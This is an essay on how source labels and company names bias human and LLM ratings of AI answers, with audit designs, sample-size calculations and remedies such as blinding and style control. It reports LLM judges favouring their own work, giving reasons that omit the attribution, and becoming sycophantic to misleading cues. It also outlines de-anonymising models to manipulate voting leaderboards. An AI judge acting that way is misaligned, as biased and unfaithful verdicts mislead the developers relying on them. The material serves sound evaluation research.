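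In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the posts with no names, the correct names, or one of two sets of false names made by swapping the real ones. The table shows how often each model chose its own post as the best of the three.

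| Judge | No names | Own post labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% |

For Gemini, the second column shows results under the correct label. When the same posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. Across the experiment, preferences changed by up to 50 percentage points, while ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed by no more than 12. When judges have to choose a single winner, a small difference in scores can become a large difference in votes.

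The experiment used only ten titles, so a few unusual posts could have affected the results, and Saraf and colleagues report no margins of error. Each swap also changed the names on all three posts at once, so a post labelled "Gemini" may have lost votes partly because a rival had gained Claude's name. The labels were real names, so a judge that favoured "Claude" might have been responding to Claude's reputation or, if the judge was Claude, to the idea that the post was its own.

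In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of reputation by labelling work only as "your own selection" or "another language model". They removed the influence of writing style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each judge rated pairs of sets, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored about equally without labels. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The actual source of the selection had no significant effect.

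All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as someone else's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges scored higher under the "own" label and lower under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other label. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A label can therefore change which strengths a judge sees in a text, as well as its overall score.

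*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found a smaller effect. Across 40 versions of language models, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model judging it instead of another model. But the label made no difference to whether models corrected wrong answers. All 34 versions in that test corrected every wrong answer under both labels, in more than 1,000 responses per label.

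The label thus shifted the rating slightly without making any model keep a mistake. But the success rate was 100%, too high to reveal any difference the label might make, and Satla and Nagaraj caution that the result may not hold for new tasks. A label could matter for errors that models catch only half the time. The effect on ratings was smaller than it was for story ingredients, which have no correct solution. This is consistent with the idea that judges rely on labels less when they can check an answer.

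The stated source still affects newer judges. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four of his own texts, and changed only the stated file name (for example, to "Document_from_Claude"). On average, GPT marked the texts 0.09 points out of ten lower under AI names than under human or neutral ones, and Gemini marked them 0.20 lower, but Claude marked them 0.12 higher. These shifts are much smaller than the largest that Saraf and colleagues found, which would be about 1.2 points on the same scale.

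The averages hid larger effects on particular texts. Claude marked a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, but an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Popov then tested 90 texts written by AI models. All three judges marked them 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under AI names. But for Claude, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was the same from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. When a label's effect depends on the text, putting the same label on two answers does not cancel the effect.

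Other kinds of source matter too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models largely agreed with one another about unattributed statements, but less so when the statements had named sources. Every model agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people, and the effect was strongest in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Popov found only a slight penalty for the name Chen compared with Sergey, about 0.05 points from two judges and none from the third.

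A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal that the source influenced its rating. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favoured answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an ordinary human, an AI model and an unknown source. They rarely or never mentioned the attribution in their written reasons.

### Did the judges learn this from people?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, asked people and LLM judges to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions. Forty people gave an average of 3.80 out of five to answers labelled as human and 3.67 to answers labelled as AI-generated, with the true author balanced across the labels. All eight LLM judges also rated answers higher when they were labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

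The paper also reports how several open models distributed their attention, the numerical weights that a language model assigns to different parts of its input. Per word, the models gave the label more attention than the answer, especially when the label was "human". The people in the experiment also looked at the label more often when it was "human". A meaningless label, "[TAG]", received the most attention of all, which weakens this resemblance. The swapped labels are much better evidence that a label's meaning changed the rating, because attention to a label does not establish this.

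Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to rely on labels as people do. Haverals and Martin make a similar suggestion about literary style. In their follow-up experiment, the human label gave a 25.8-percentage-point advantage among LLM judges, nearly twice the effect on people in the main experiment. Similarly, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) found in *From Expectation to Evaluation* that higher expectations led both people and models to rate equally good suggestions more favourably.

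A shared habit could also come from pretraining, the stage before preference training in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. That text contains many complaints about AI writing and much deference to experts. Preference data often consists of pairs of unlabelled AI answers, and a reward model can't learn from these that a human label deserves a higher score. To produce the shared habit from such pairs, preference training would have to teach a more general habit of deferring to cues in the prompt.

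Models also fail to show the habit in a task where people show it strongly. Nahar and colleagues gave their labelled comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same instructions they gave their human participants. The models rated the logic nearly the same whatever the label, and no difference between labels was significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the judges in *Label Effects*, so the same models can respond to a label when rating trust in health advice and largely ignore it when rating an argument. If preference training had simply copied the human habit, the models should have rated bad arguments more generously when they were labelled as human, as people did.

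A study of other biases helps to identify which stage of training is responsible. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models on each other's example instructions and answers, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only those examples.

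In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong option, would make a model abandon a correct answer. In four of five model families, the pretrained version did so less than 5% as often as the finished one. The developers of one family, OLMo-2, had released versions from each stage of training. In these, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after training on example answers, the largest change between stages. This stage came before any training on preferences.

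The two results are compatible, since pretraining may determine which biases a model is prone to and later training may determine whether they show in its answers. Neither result suggests that preference ratings are the main cause, but neither study tested source labels, and the evidence about training stages comes from a single model family. A direct test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers, the first on ratings from raters who saw source labels and the second on ratings from raters who did not. If preference training passes on raters' reliance on source labels, the first copy should rely on them more when it later acts as a judge.

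## How can source effects be detected?

A developer can check its ratings for source effects before training a model on them. The strongest tests assign company names to answers at random, while the weakest look for suspicious patterns in existing ratings.

### Swapping the names

The label-swap experiment has a precursor in language research, known as the matched-guise technique. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues used it to study how Canadians judged speakers of English and French. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men each recorded the same philosophical passage in both languages. Listeners heard these eight recordings and two by other men, and rated each speaker without being told that some voices came up twice. Each man's two recordings had the same voice and message, so Lambert's group attributed differences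 in his ratings to the language.

Lambert's group saw no sign that listeners had recognised the repeated voices, but Soukup notes that they gave no direct evidence, such as having asked the listeners. She tested whether the repetition needed to be hidden by telling 123 Austrian students that they would hear three speakers twice each, in standard German and in dialect. The students still rated the two versions differently. One female speaker scored 4.09 out of five for sounding educated in standard German and 3.27 in dialect. However, Soukup had asked how the speakers would come across to a public audience, so the students may have been reporting stereotypes they didn't share. Telling raters about the repetition would probably work less well with AI answers, because a dialect changes how a speaker sounds, while changing the company name on an answer leaves the text the same. A rater who knows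 this will probably try to give both versions the same score.

One advantage of written answers over voices is that a text stays exactly the same under every name. Another of Soukup's speakers seemed much less likeable in standard German than in dialect (2.49 against 3.61), while the other two showed no significant difference. Soukup suspects that something in the speaker's delivery, such as pitch or tone of voice, caused the difference.

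The AI version works because, with enough raters, random assignment should make the groups who see different names similar in strictness, values and tastes. Any remaining difference in their average ratings is then due to the name. With three companies, the names can rotate so that every text appears under each name, as in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. In that study, the names affected the model judges' ratings of informativeness most and of conciseness least. An experiment with people could usefully include both kinds of question, since raters can see for themselves whether an answer is short.

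Label swaps can miss a real effect if raters overlook the label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice labelled as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. The instructions gave the label, with three reminders, but 288 of 931 participants could not recall their instructions afterwards. Among the rest, the human label raised quality ratings by about 0.17 points out of five, but this did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set. In a second experiment, they repeated the label on every page with an icon. Ratings then averaged 3.91 under the human label and 3.60 under the AI label. The clearer label may explain the larger gap, though chance could account for some of it.

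Festor and colleagues excluded people who failed the recall question, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. Three equal groups would have had about 310 people each, but 268 remained in the AI group, 218 in the human group and 155 in the group with no label, so the remaining groups may have differed in attentiveness. It is safer to analyse everyone under the label they were assigned and report the result for attentive raters separately.

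### Identical answers under two names

A more direct test is to show raters two copies of the same answer side by side, labeled with different company names, and ask which is better. The text is identical, so if raters consistently prefer the copy with a particular name, the name must be the reason.

Each company's name has to appear first and second equally often, because position can also affect which answer raters prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, reports a 5.1% preference difference in favour of the answer shown second. Stronger models may have written more of those answers, but raters may also favour what they read last. If one company's name always appeared second, a tendency to favour the second answer would look like a source effect.

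Pairs of identical answers are better for detecting source effects than pairs that only seem equally good. When two answers in that dataset had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Raters may notice that the two answers are identical, guess the purpose and try to look fair. Mixing a few identical pairs into a long series of ordinary ones makes this less likely. Developers can also use short factual questions, which two chatbots sometimes answer in exactly the same words. They can then show both chatbots' names truthfully.

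Raters should be able to call a tie, which is the correct verdict here. Without that option, raters who see no difference still have to choose, and a slight preference for a name can decide all their votes. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept ties when they asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer, and used a version of the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for ties and for the order of the two answers.

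This test measures how a name affects raters' judgments when the answers don't otherwise differ. It can't show whether the name would outweigh a real difference in quality, so a developer also needs to swap labels on pairs in which one answer is better.

### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose raters choose company A's name over company B's in 55% of identical pairs. To tell this from an even split, a developer needs roughly

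n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4d²)

independent judgements, not counting ties. The formula comes from Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*. Here d is the distance from an even split, or 0.05. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a name with no effect would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a true 55% split. So

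n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) = 7.84 / 0.01 = 784

For 90% power, the number of judgements needed rises to 1,051. Halving the distance from 50% quadruples that number, so small effects take many judgements to detect.

| True split | Judgements needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 196 |
| 55% to 45% | 784 |
| 52% to 48% | 4,900 |
| 51% to 49% | 19,600 |

These figures assume every judgement is independent, but judgements from the same rater partly repeat the same information, because someone who dislikes company A tends to vote against it each time. *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial, corrects for this by multiplying the number of judgements by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number from each rater and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. With 20 judgements each and r = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the developer needs about 2,270 judgements from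 114 raters. With 50 each, it needs about 4,630 judgements from 93 raters. At this correlation, the developer needs at least 79 raters, however many judgements each one gives.

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the size of the effect. For a source effect, this estimate is rough, since with 50 judgements the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A pilot can detect a large effect but can't rule out a five-point effect.

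### Comparing named and blind ratings

A developer that doesn't want to show false names can give one random group of raters the true names and another group no names. If the developer's answers win 52% of blind votes but 47% of named ones, showing the names lowered their win rate by five percentage points. Parshakov and colleagues used this method with human and AI answers. Ai and colleagues compared the same pairs of answers with and without a "Sponsored" label on the advertisement, and found that the label shifted people's preferences towards placing the advertisement at the end.

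This comparison measures the practical effect of showing names in an ordinary rating task. It doesn't show what the same answer would have scored under a rival's name, and it understates the effect if blind raters recognise the models. It also needs more data than a label swap. Detecting a five-point change between two groups takes about 1,570 judgements in each. In a label swap, the name helps an answer in one group and hurts it in the other, so a five-point effect produces a ten-point gap, which takes only 392 judgements in each group to detect.

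Researchers can also ask blind raters who they think wrote each answer, which helps to show whether hiding the names worked. Raters should guess after rating, because Zhu and colleagues' workers guessed first and so had the source in mind when they chose. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 annotators, on the same page, which answer looked more human and which they preferred. It told them to make the two judgments separately, but a shared page makes it easy for one judgment to influence the other.

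Even if raters guess the source after rating an answer, their guess may reflect how much they liked it. A separate group can instead guess the source without rating anything, and their accuracy shows which answers have a recognisable source. If blind and named ratings differ mainly for answers whose source people can't recognise, recognition is probably reducing the measured effect for the others.

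### Following ratings across a scandal

An event study compares ratings before and after something changes a company's reputation. OpenAI's Pentagon deal was such an event, but the people who reviewed ChatGPT that day chose to do so and may not have been typical users. A better study would compare the same users' ratings of a model that stays the same throughout.

Suppose the share of thumbs-up ratings falls from 80% to 74% after a scandal. Over the same weeks, a blind panel's approval of similar answers from the same model falls from 80% to 79%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that raters' severity can drift over time, so the panel's one-point fall could reflect a general rise in standards. Subtracting it from the six-point fall in thumbs-up ratings leaves five points that the scandal may explain.

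The subtraction assumes that, without the scandal, users' ratings and panel members' ratings would have changed by the same amount. Users may also have started asking about different things. If the angriest users have left, the remaining thumbs ratings understate the effect. Tracking the same users over time helps only with those who keep rating.

Even millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't fully solve these problems, because the ratings all surround the same event, and other news that week could have affected every user at once. Lee shows that if all the judgements share a correlation of just 0.001, no number of them can provide as much information as 1,051 independent ones. Ratings from around several scandals at different companies would be better evidence than more ratings from around one.

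### Splitting the variation

Another approach estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each part of the process:

rating = average + answer + rater + source + (rater × source) + error

The rater term measures how generous a rater is overall. The source term measures the average effect of a company's name on ratings, and the rater × source term measures how far each rater departs from that average, so it can reveal opposing reactions that cancel out on average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend models of this general kind for AI evaluation, partly because they show where variation comes from.

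*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) splits human ratings of how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Differences between the learners' responses had a variance of 0.871, and differences in raters' severity had a variance of 0.145. The remaining 0.391 combined random error with raters' reactions to particular responses. The reliability of one rater's scores, meaning how consistently they rank the responses, was

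0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69

Averaging three raters' scores divides the 0.391 by three and raises the reliability to 0.87. But high reliability is not evidence against a source effect. If raters all dislike one company and can see its name, they will all mark its answers down, and their shared dislike will appear in the model as a difference between answers.

Large differences between raters are not evidence of a source effect. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the rater accounted for about 29% of the variation in quality ratings and the text for about 19%. Raters can differ this much simply because some are more generous than others.

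Sachdeva and Boudol used a related model to test whether raters treat particular groups differently. Their raters were nine language models judging hate speech aimed at 14 groups. Of the 126 combinations of rater and group, 82 showed a statistically significant difference from the rater's usual severity. The same method can test raters' treatment of companies by adding a term, γ, to the severity formula from the first section:

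log[P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ − γ

A rater with γ = 0.5 for a company is stricter with that company than with others, so her odds of giving it the next score up are about 39% lower.

Both models add an estimate of how much the effect differs between people, but they still need names to be assigned at random. Otherwise, a rater × source difference might reflect a sincere dislike of the company's writing style.

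### When groups agree on quality but not on an answer

Test designers use differential item functioning to check for unfair questions. Suppose two groups of students are equally good at mathematics, but one group does much worse on a question about cricket scores. The question may be testing knowledge of cricket. Designers find such questions by comparing students of the same overall ability from the two groups.

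For AI ratings, the "item" is an answer with a name attached. Suppose supporters and critics of a company both give a set of unnamed answers an average of 4.0 stars, and broadly agree about which are best. Supporters then give another answer, shown under the company's name, 4.1 stars, while critics give it 3.4. Since the groups agreed about the unnamed answers, they are reacting differently to this answer or its label.

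The comparison has to begin with answers that don't name their source, to show how strict each rater is in general. If the company's name appeared on every answer, its critics would look like strict raters, and adjusting for strictness would remove the effect the check was meant to find. A difference between the groups could also come from the content, especially if the answer is about politics. Researchers can test this by putting a rival's name on the same answer. If the gap remains, the groups probably disagree about the text.

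### Why a correlation is not enough

Checking whether people who dislike a company give its answers lower ratings can't replace these tests, because bad answers may have caused the dislike, and some people give everything low scores.

Festor and colleagues found that people with positive attitudes to AI rated advice higher for quality and empathy. Their analysis combined ratings of advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI, so a general tendency to give high scores could explain the link. To test for a source effect, they would need to check whether attitudes to AI predicted ratings more strongly under the AI label than under the human one.

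The same applies to companies. If raters' opinions of a company have a correlation of 0.30 with their ratings when its name is visible and 0.28 when it is hidden, the name adds little. If the correlation instead falls close to zero when the name is hidden, a source effect is much more likely. Randomly assigning whether raters see the name makes this comparison informative.

### A full audit

A developer that employs paid raters and also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its chatbot could start by choosing 200 prompts on a range of topics, including some whose answers raters can't easily check. A fixed set is useful because prompts add noise. Lee found that win rates varied between prompts about 1.5 times as much on Arena, where visitors write their own, as on a curated test. The developer's model and a rival's would each answer every prompt, and staff would remove any phrase in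 which a model identifies itself.

At least a week beforehand, 500 raters give their opinions of many companies in a separate survey, so that it doesn't serve as a reminder. Each rater then judges 36 pairs of answers:

- 10 pairs without names, which come first so that the names don't encourage guessing.
- 20 pairs with the two companies' names assigned at random.
- 3 pairs of identical answers under the two names, mixed in with the others.
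- 3 earlier pairs with the order reversed, to check consistency.

The idea of showing raters the same pair of answers again in reverse order comes from *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in several languages. It repeated 10% of its comparisons this way and found that people gave the same verdict over 90% of the time. At the end of the test, raters say which names they saw and guess who wrote a few of the unnamed answers. The developer then tells them that some names were false. The developer should not replace human raters with LLM judges to save money, since even the most consistent models that Ai and colleagues tested reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the order changed.

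The main result is the share of votes won by answers labelled with the developer's name, excluding ties. Because the names are assigned at random, this share should be half if raters ignore them. If a quarter of the 10,000 named judgements are ties, 7,500 remain, or 15 per rater. With a correlation of 0.1 within raters, these are equivalent to about 3,125 independent judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

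Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside a product are harder to test because users know which chatbot they opened. The developer can show the chatbot's name and logo beside the rating buttons for a random half of users but not for the rest. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% in the share of thumbs up takes about 25,600 users in each half, with one rating from each. As with the sentence about Renzi's government, this test measures only the effect of a reminder. The developer should also compare how many users in each half leave a rating, since the logo could affect who responds.

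To detect the rest of the effect, the company can ask permission to show a sample of rated conversations to the blind panel. If critics of the company give fewer thumbs-up than supporters to conversations that the panel rates equally, the difference may be a source effect, or the critics may have wanted something that the panel couldn't see. If the company repeats this every month with a fixed version of the model, it will have a baseline for comparison if a scandal occurs.

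### What would count as no important effect?

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that names have no effect. Lee makes the same point about comparisons between models, where a study with too few judgements can easily miss a real difference. To show that any effect of names is too small to matter, the developer has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and then show that the true effect is probably smaller.

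Suppose it decides that a shift of three percentage points, equivalent to about 21 Elo points, would matter. The whole 95% confidence interval for the share of votes won by its own name must lie between 47% and 53%. With a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, the observed share has to fall between about 48.8% and 51.2%. If names have no effect, this audit has about an 84% chance of meeting that standard. A leaderboard whose top models are ten Elo points apart would need a stricter limit and many more raters.

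The average alone isn't enough, because supporters' and critics' biases could cancel out. The developer should calculate the same interval for each group. If each contains half the raters, the margin of error grows to about 2.5 points, so a limit of five points is more realistic than three. The rater × source variation should also be small, and most raters should remember the source names. Otherwise, the audit may have found no effect only because raters didn't notice the labels.

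For thumbs ratings, the developer could require the interval for the logo's effect to lie within one percentage point of zero. Meeting that limit would show that reminding users of the company makes little difference to their ratings. Users' opinions of the company could still affect the ratings, because users who don't see the logo still know whose chatbot they are rating.

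## What would correct source effects, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to hide the company's name. Raters who don't know which company an answer came from can't react to the company, whether by substitution, inference or protest. But some raters work out the source, and users of a product already know it.

### Hiding the source

Arena, the blind voting site formerly called LMArena, counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. It also picks two new anonymous models after each vote, even within the same chat, so the names a voter has just seen don't identify the next pair.

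Some voters try to identify a model by asking who it is. LMArena uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?" and discards the votes from those conversations, which made up less than 4% of all votes (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The site began applying this filter more consistently in January 2026 (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The filter removes few votes, but it doesn't detect voters who recognise a model by its style.

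Blind voting protects better against a voter's passing grudge than against an organised protest, because people seem to be poor at recognising models but a determined voter can use software to identify them. The method in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* identifies the model behind a reply more than 95% of the time. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena without defences such as bot protection, an attacker needed only about a thousand votes to change the rankings.

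Researchers can disguise an answer's style as well as hide the model's name. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removes distinctive formatting and stylistic markers, where possible, before LLM judges rank the answers. But the judges then rate an edited text that no user will receive. If the editing took the warmth out of a reply to a bereaved user, it would remove part of what made the reply good. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports the same problem with images, which can become less faithful when altered to hide their origin.

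Raters may also guess the source without being asked. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on fallacious comments, some participants suspected that comments labeled as human-written came from AI because the writing was so polished, and others suspected that comments labeled as AI-written came from a person because of typos. Raters who see no label have even more reason to guess.

Even imperfect blinding can make a large difference. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, workers slightly preferred the AI-written texts when they saw no labels, but chose them much less often when the texts were correctly labeled. No comparable result exists for company names. But blinding also prevents raters from using a company's record, which can help them judge answers they can't check.

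An in-product rating can't be blind, because the user chose the product. The developer can show two of its own answers and ask which is better, so that most of the source effect cancels out. The developer then learns which answer users prefer, but not whether either is good. A blind panel can rate saved conversations, but its members don't know whether the answer solved the user's problem.

Arena has tried a compromise between ordinary use and blind voting. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of the sessions in which visitors chat directly with a model into votes between two randomly chosen models. These sessions contain longer and harder prompts than usual. But Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Visitors may have been using that company's model because they liked its style, or a model may be better at continuing a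 conversation that a related model began. Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry formula to remove the advantage, whatever its cause.

### Adjusting the scores

Arena had already used such terms to adjust for writing style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they call style control. With one feature of style, the formula becomes

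P(A beats B) = σ(qA − qB + λx)

where x is the difference between the two answers in that feature and λ is the weight that voters appear to give it. The original version had four such terms, for length, headers, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues measure each difference relative to the total for both answers. An answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as barely shorter than one of 520, with a difference of −0.02, but an answer of 20 tokens counts as much shorter than one of 40, at −0.33. When they applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

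Style control does not correct a source effect, because it contains no information about what voters think of any company. A developer with a measure of raters' attitudes or expectations could use the same method to correct a source effect, but experience with style control shows what can go wrong.

The best evidence comes from Compar:IA, a blind voting site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models. After controlling for the competing models and other formatting, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with that much more bold text would win 1.19/2.19 ≈ 54% of votes, and correcting for bold text would take about 30 Elo points from its model's lead.

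Small advantages like this can add up to large changes in rank. On the live site in July 2026, switching on the adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to win is not independent evidence that the adjustment corrected the ranking, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly weakened the agreement with all seven, although each change was small enough to be due to chance.

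One explanation is that better models also tend to organise their answers better, in which case adjusting for formatting removes some of their real advantage. Another is that formatting sways voters regardless of content, and the tests measure abilities that voters care little about. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this would take an experiment that varied the presentation and kept the content fixed.

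Two smaller projects found no clear benefit either. In *RSI Arena* (2026), style control reduced the spread of ten models' scores from 365 points to 208, but the scores' correlation with progress on benchmarks hardly changed, going from 0.73 to 0.72. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians, and the scores before and after adjustment correlated at 0.96. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the votes, most often an answer's depth and detail. Long answers often contain more detail, so adjusting for length could remove something these clinicians valued.

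The same risk applies to a model's persona. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Very positive answers had won 64% of votes against neutral ones. After the adjustment, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena warns that positive answers may also be better. Whether to adjust for tone depends on the purpose of the rating. Cheerfulness shouldn't count in a ranking of factual accuracy, but it probably should in a ranking of chatbots for people who want company.

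### Adjusting for expectations

Morabito and colleagues argue that any evaluation based on users' judgement should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected of it. They suggest a short questionnaire alongside the rating. In their experiment, the effect of the landing page did not vary with how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them. General questions about AI may therefore be a poor substitute for asking what someone expects from the model they are about to use.

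In an invented example, users give a new model 4.2 stars on average and an old one 3.4. Before using them, they expected 6 out of 7 from the new model and 4 from the old one. Among users of the same model, each extra point of expectation goes with 0.2 more stars. The two-point difference in expectations therefore accounts for 0.4 stars, and the adjusted lead of the new model is

(4.2 − 3.4) − 0.2 × (6 − 4) = 0.4 stars

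This adjustment is right if advertising raised users' expectations and the expectations raised their ratings. But the survey results would look the same if some users work in fields the new model handles well. These users would expect good answers because they have had them before, and would give high ratings because the latest answer is good too. Expectations would then have no effect on the ratings, the whole lead of 0.8 stars would be real, and the adjustment would wrongly remove half of it.

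An experiment could separate the two by showing randomly chosen users a more flattering description. If this raises their expectations by one point but their ratings by only 0.05 stars, the right adjustment is 0.1 stars and the lead is 0.7. A developer that can't run such an experiment should treat the adjusted score as one possible answer and report the original next to it. The questionnaire also has a drawback, because asking people what they expect may make them pay more attention to whether they got it.

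### Asking a narrower question

Breaking one broad question into several specific ones could reduce source effects. A rater's opinion of the company can more easily influence their response to "Is this a good answer?" than to "Is the stated dose within the official limit?" *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. However, the students who watched the Belgian lecturer also rated his qualities separately and still showed a halo effect. Separate questions will help only if raters can answer each one from the text.

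A rubric, or list of criteria, can also make ratings less accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers scored some of the work against detailed rubrics and also picked the better piece from pairs. Rankings based on the paired choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and the choices took less than half the time. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics can miss qualities that experts recognise but find hard to list.

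Rubric quality matters too. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators comparing 100 pairs of answers struggled when they had to follow poor rubrics written by a model. Under the same conditions, Gemini was right 83% of the time with rubrics written by people and 54% with the model's.

Neither study tested source effects. One model wrote all the legal work, so the experiment can't show whether a company's name would have swayed the lawyers' choices more than their rubric scores. Evidence from language models suggests it would. When they judged blog posts under swapped company names, the names affected their choice of the best post far more than their ratings of separate qualities. Developers may therefore do better with simple choices if raters don't know the source, but may have more to gain from specific questions if they do.

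### Supplying facts

A rater who marks a correct dose as unsafe because she can't check it needs the official limit. Letting her look it up may not be enough, since the crowdworkers in the experiment on confident wording could use Google and Wikipedia and still missed most of the errors. Putting the relevant fact next to the answer would be better.

Giving raters reference material takes expert time, and it works only for claims that someone can check. It won't help a rater judge whether a reply to a grieving person is kind. If the material is wrong or out of date, every rater who follows it will make the same mistake, and their agreement will reassure the developer.

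The evidence that facts reduce source effects is indirect. It comes from the better-informed voters in the second Nice referendum and from language models that corrected wrong answers regardless of the source label, and neither was a test of supplying facts. A proper test would give half the raters in a label-swap experiment the relevant facts and see whether the company's name mattered less to those raters.

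### Asking raters to ignore the source

The cheapest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions asking raters to correct for bias. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) found that people agreed more with a message when its source was likeable, but not when they were asked to remove any bias from their judgements. The instruction did not make them more sensitive to the quality of the arguments, so they had apparently corrected their opinions without reading any more carefully.

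A general request to be accurate is less promising. Petty and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making a judgement more important did not reduce the influence of people's mood, and they say the same can be true of a source's likeability. A careful reader who dislikes a company may find more reasons to criticise its answer, so paying raters more for careful work won't necessarily remove a source effect. Instructions should name the problem, with wording such as "Your opinion of the company should not affect this rating."

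Telling raters to ignore the source could also backfire, because it reminds them of the company, and a critic who tries to be fair may become too generous. Some beliefs about sources may also be hard to set aside. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that, in the creative writing research mentioned earlier, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, and PsyPost describes this bias as very hard to overcome. No published experiment appears to have tested how an instruction to ignore the source affects ratings of AI answers.

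### Giving complaints somewhere else to go

Before Ireland's second referendum on the Nice Treaty, the Labour Party asked voters to save their anger at the government for another time. Labour was in opposition and had no interest in protecting the government. An AI developer could similarly ask users to keep their complaints about the company out of their ratings, but the request would be less credible because the company would plainly be protecting itself. The company would do better to offer a separate place for those complaints.

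In Gal and Rucker's consumer experiments, people were less likely to use an unrelated rating to express an opinion when they could comment separately. A chatbot could show two questions together, "How was this answer?" and "Anything to tell us about the company?" Users have to see both before answering either, because a comment box that appears after the rating comes too late to affect it. Someone also has to read the comments. If users learn that nobody does, they will go back to using the thumbs to express their opinion of the company.

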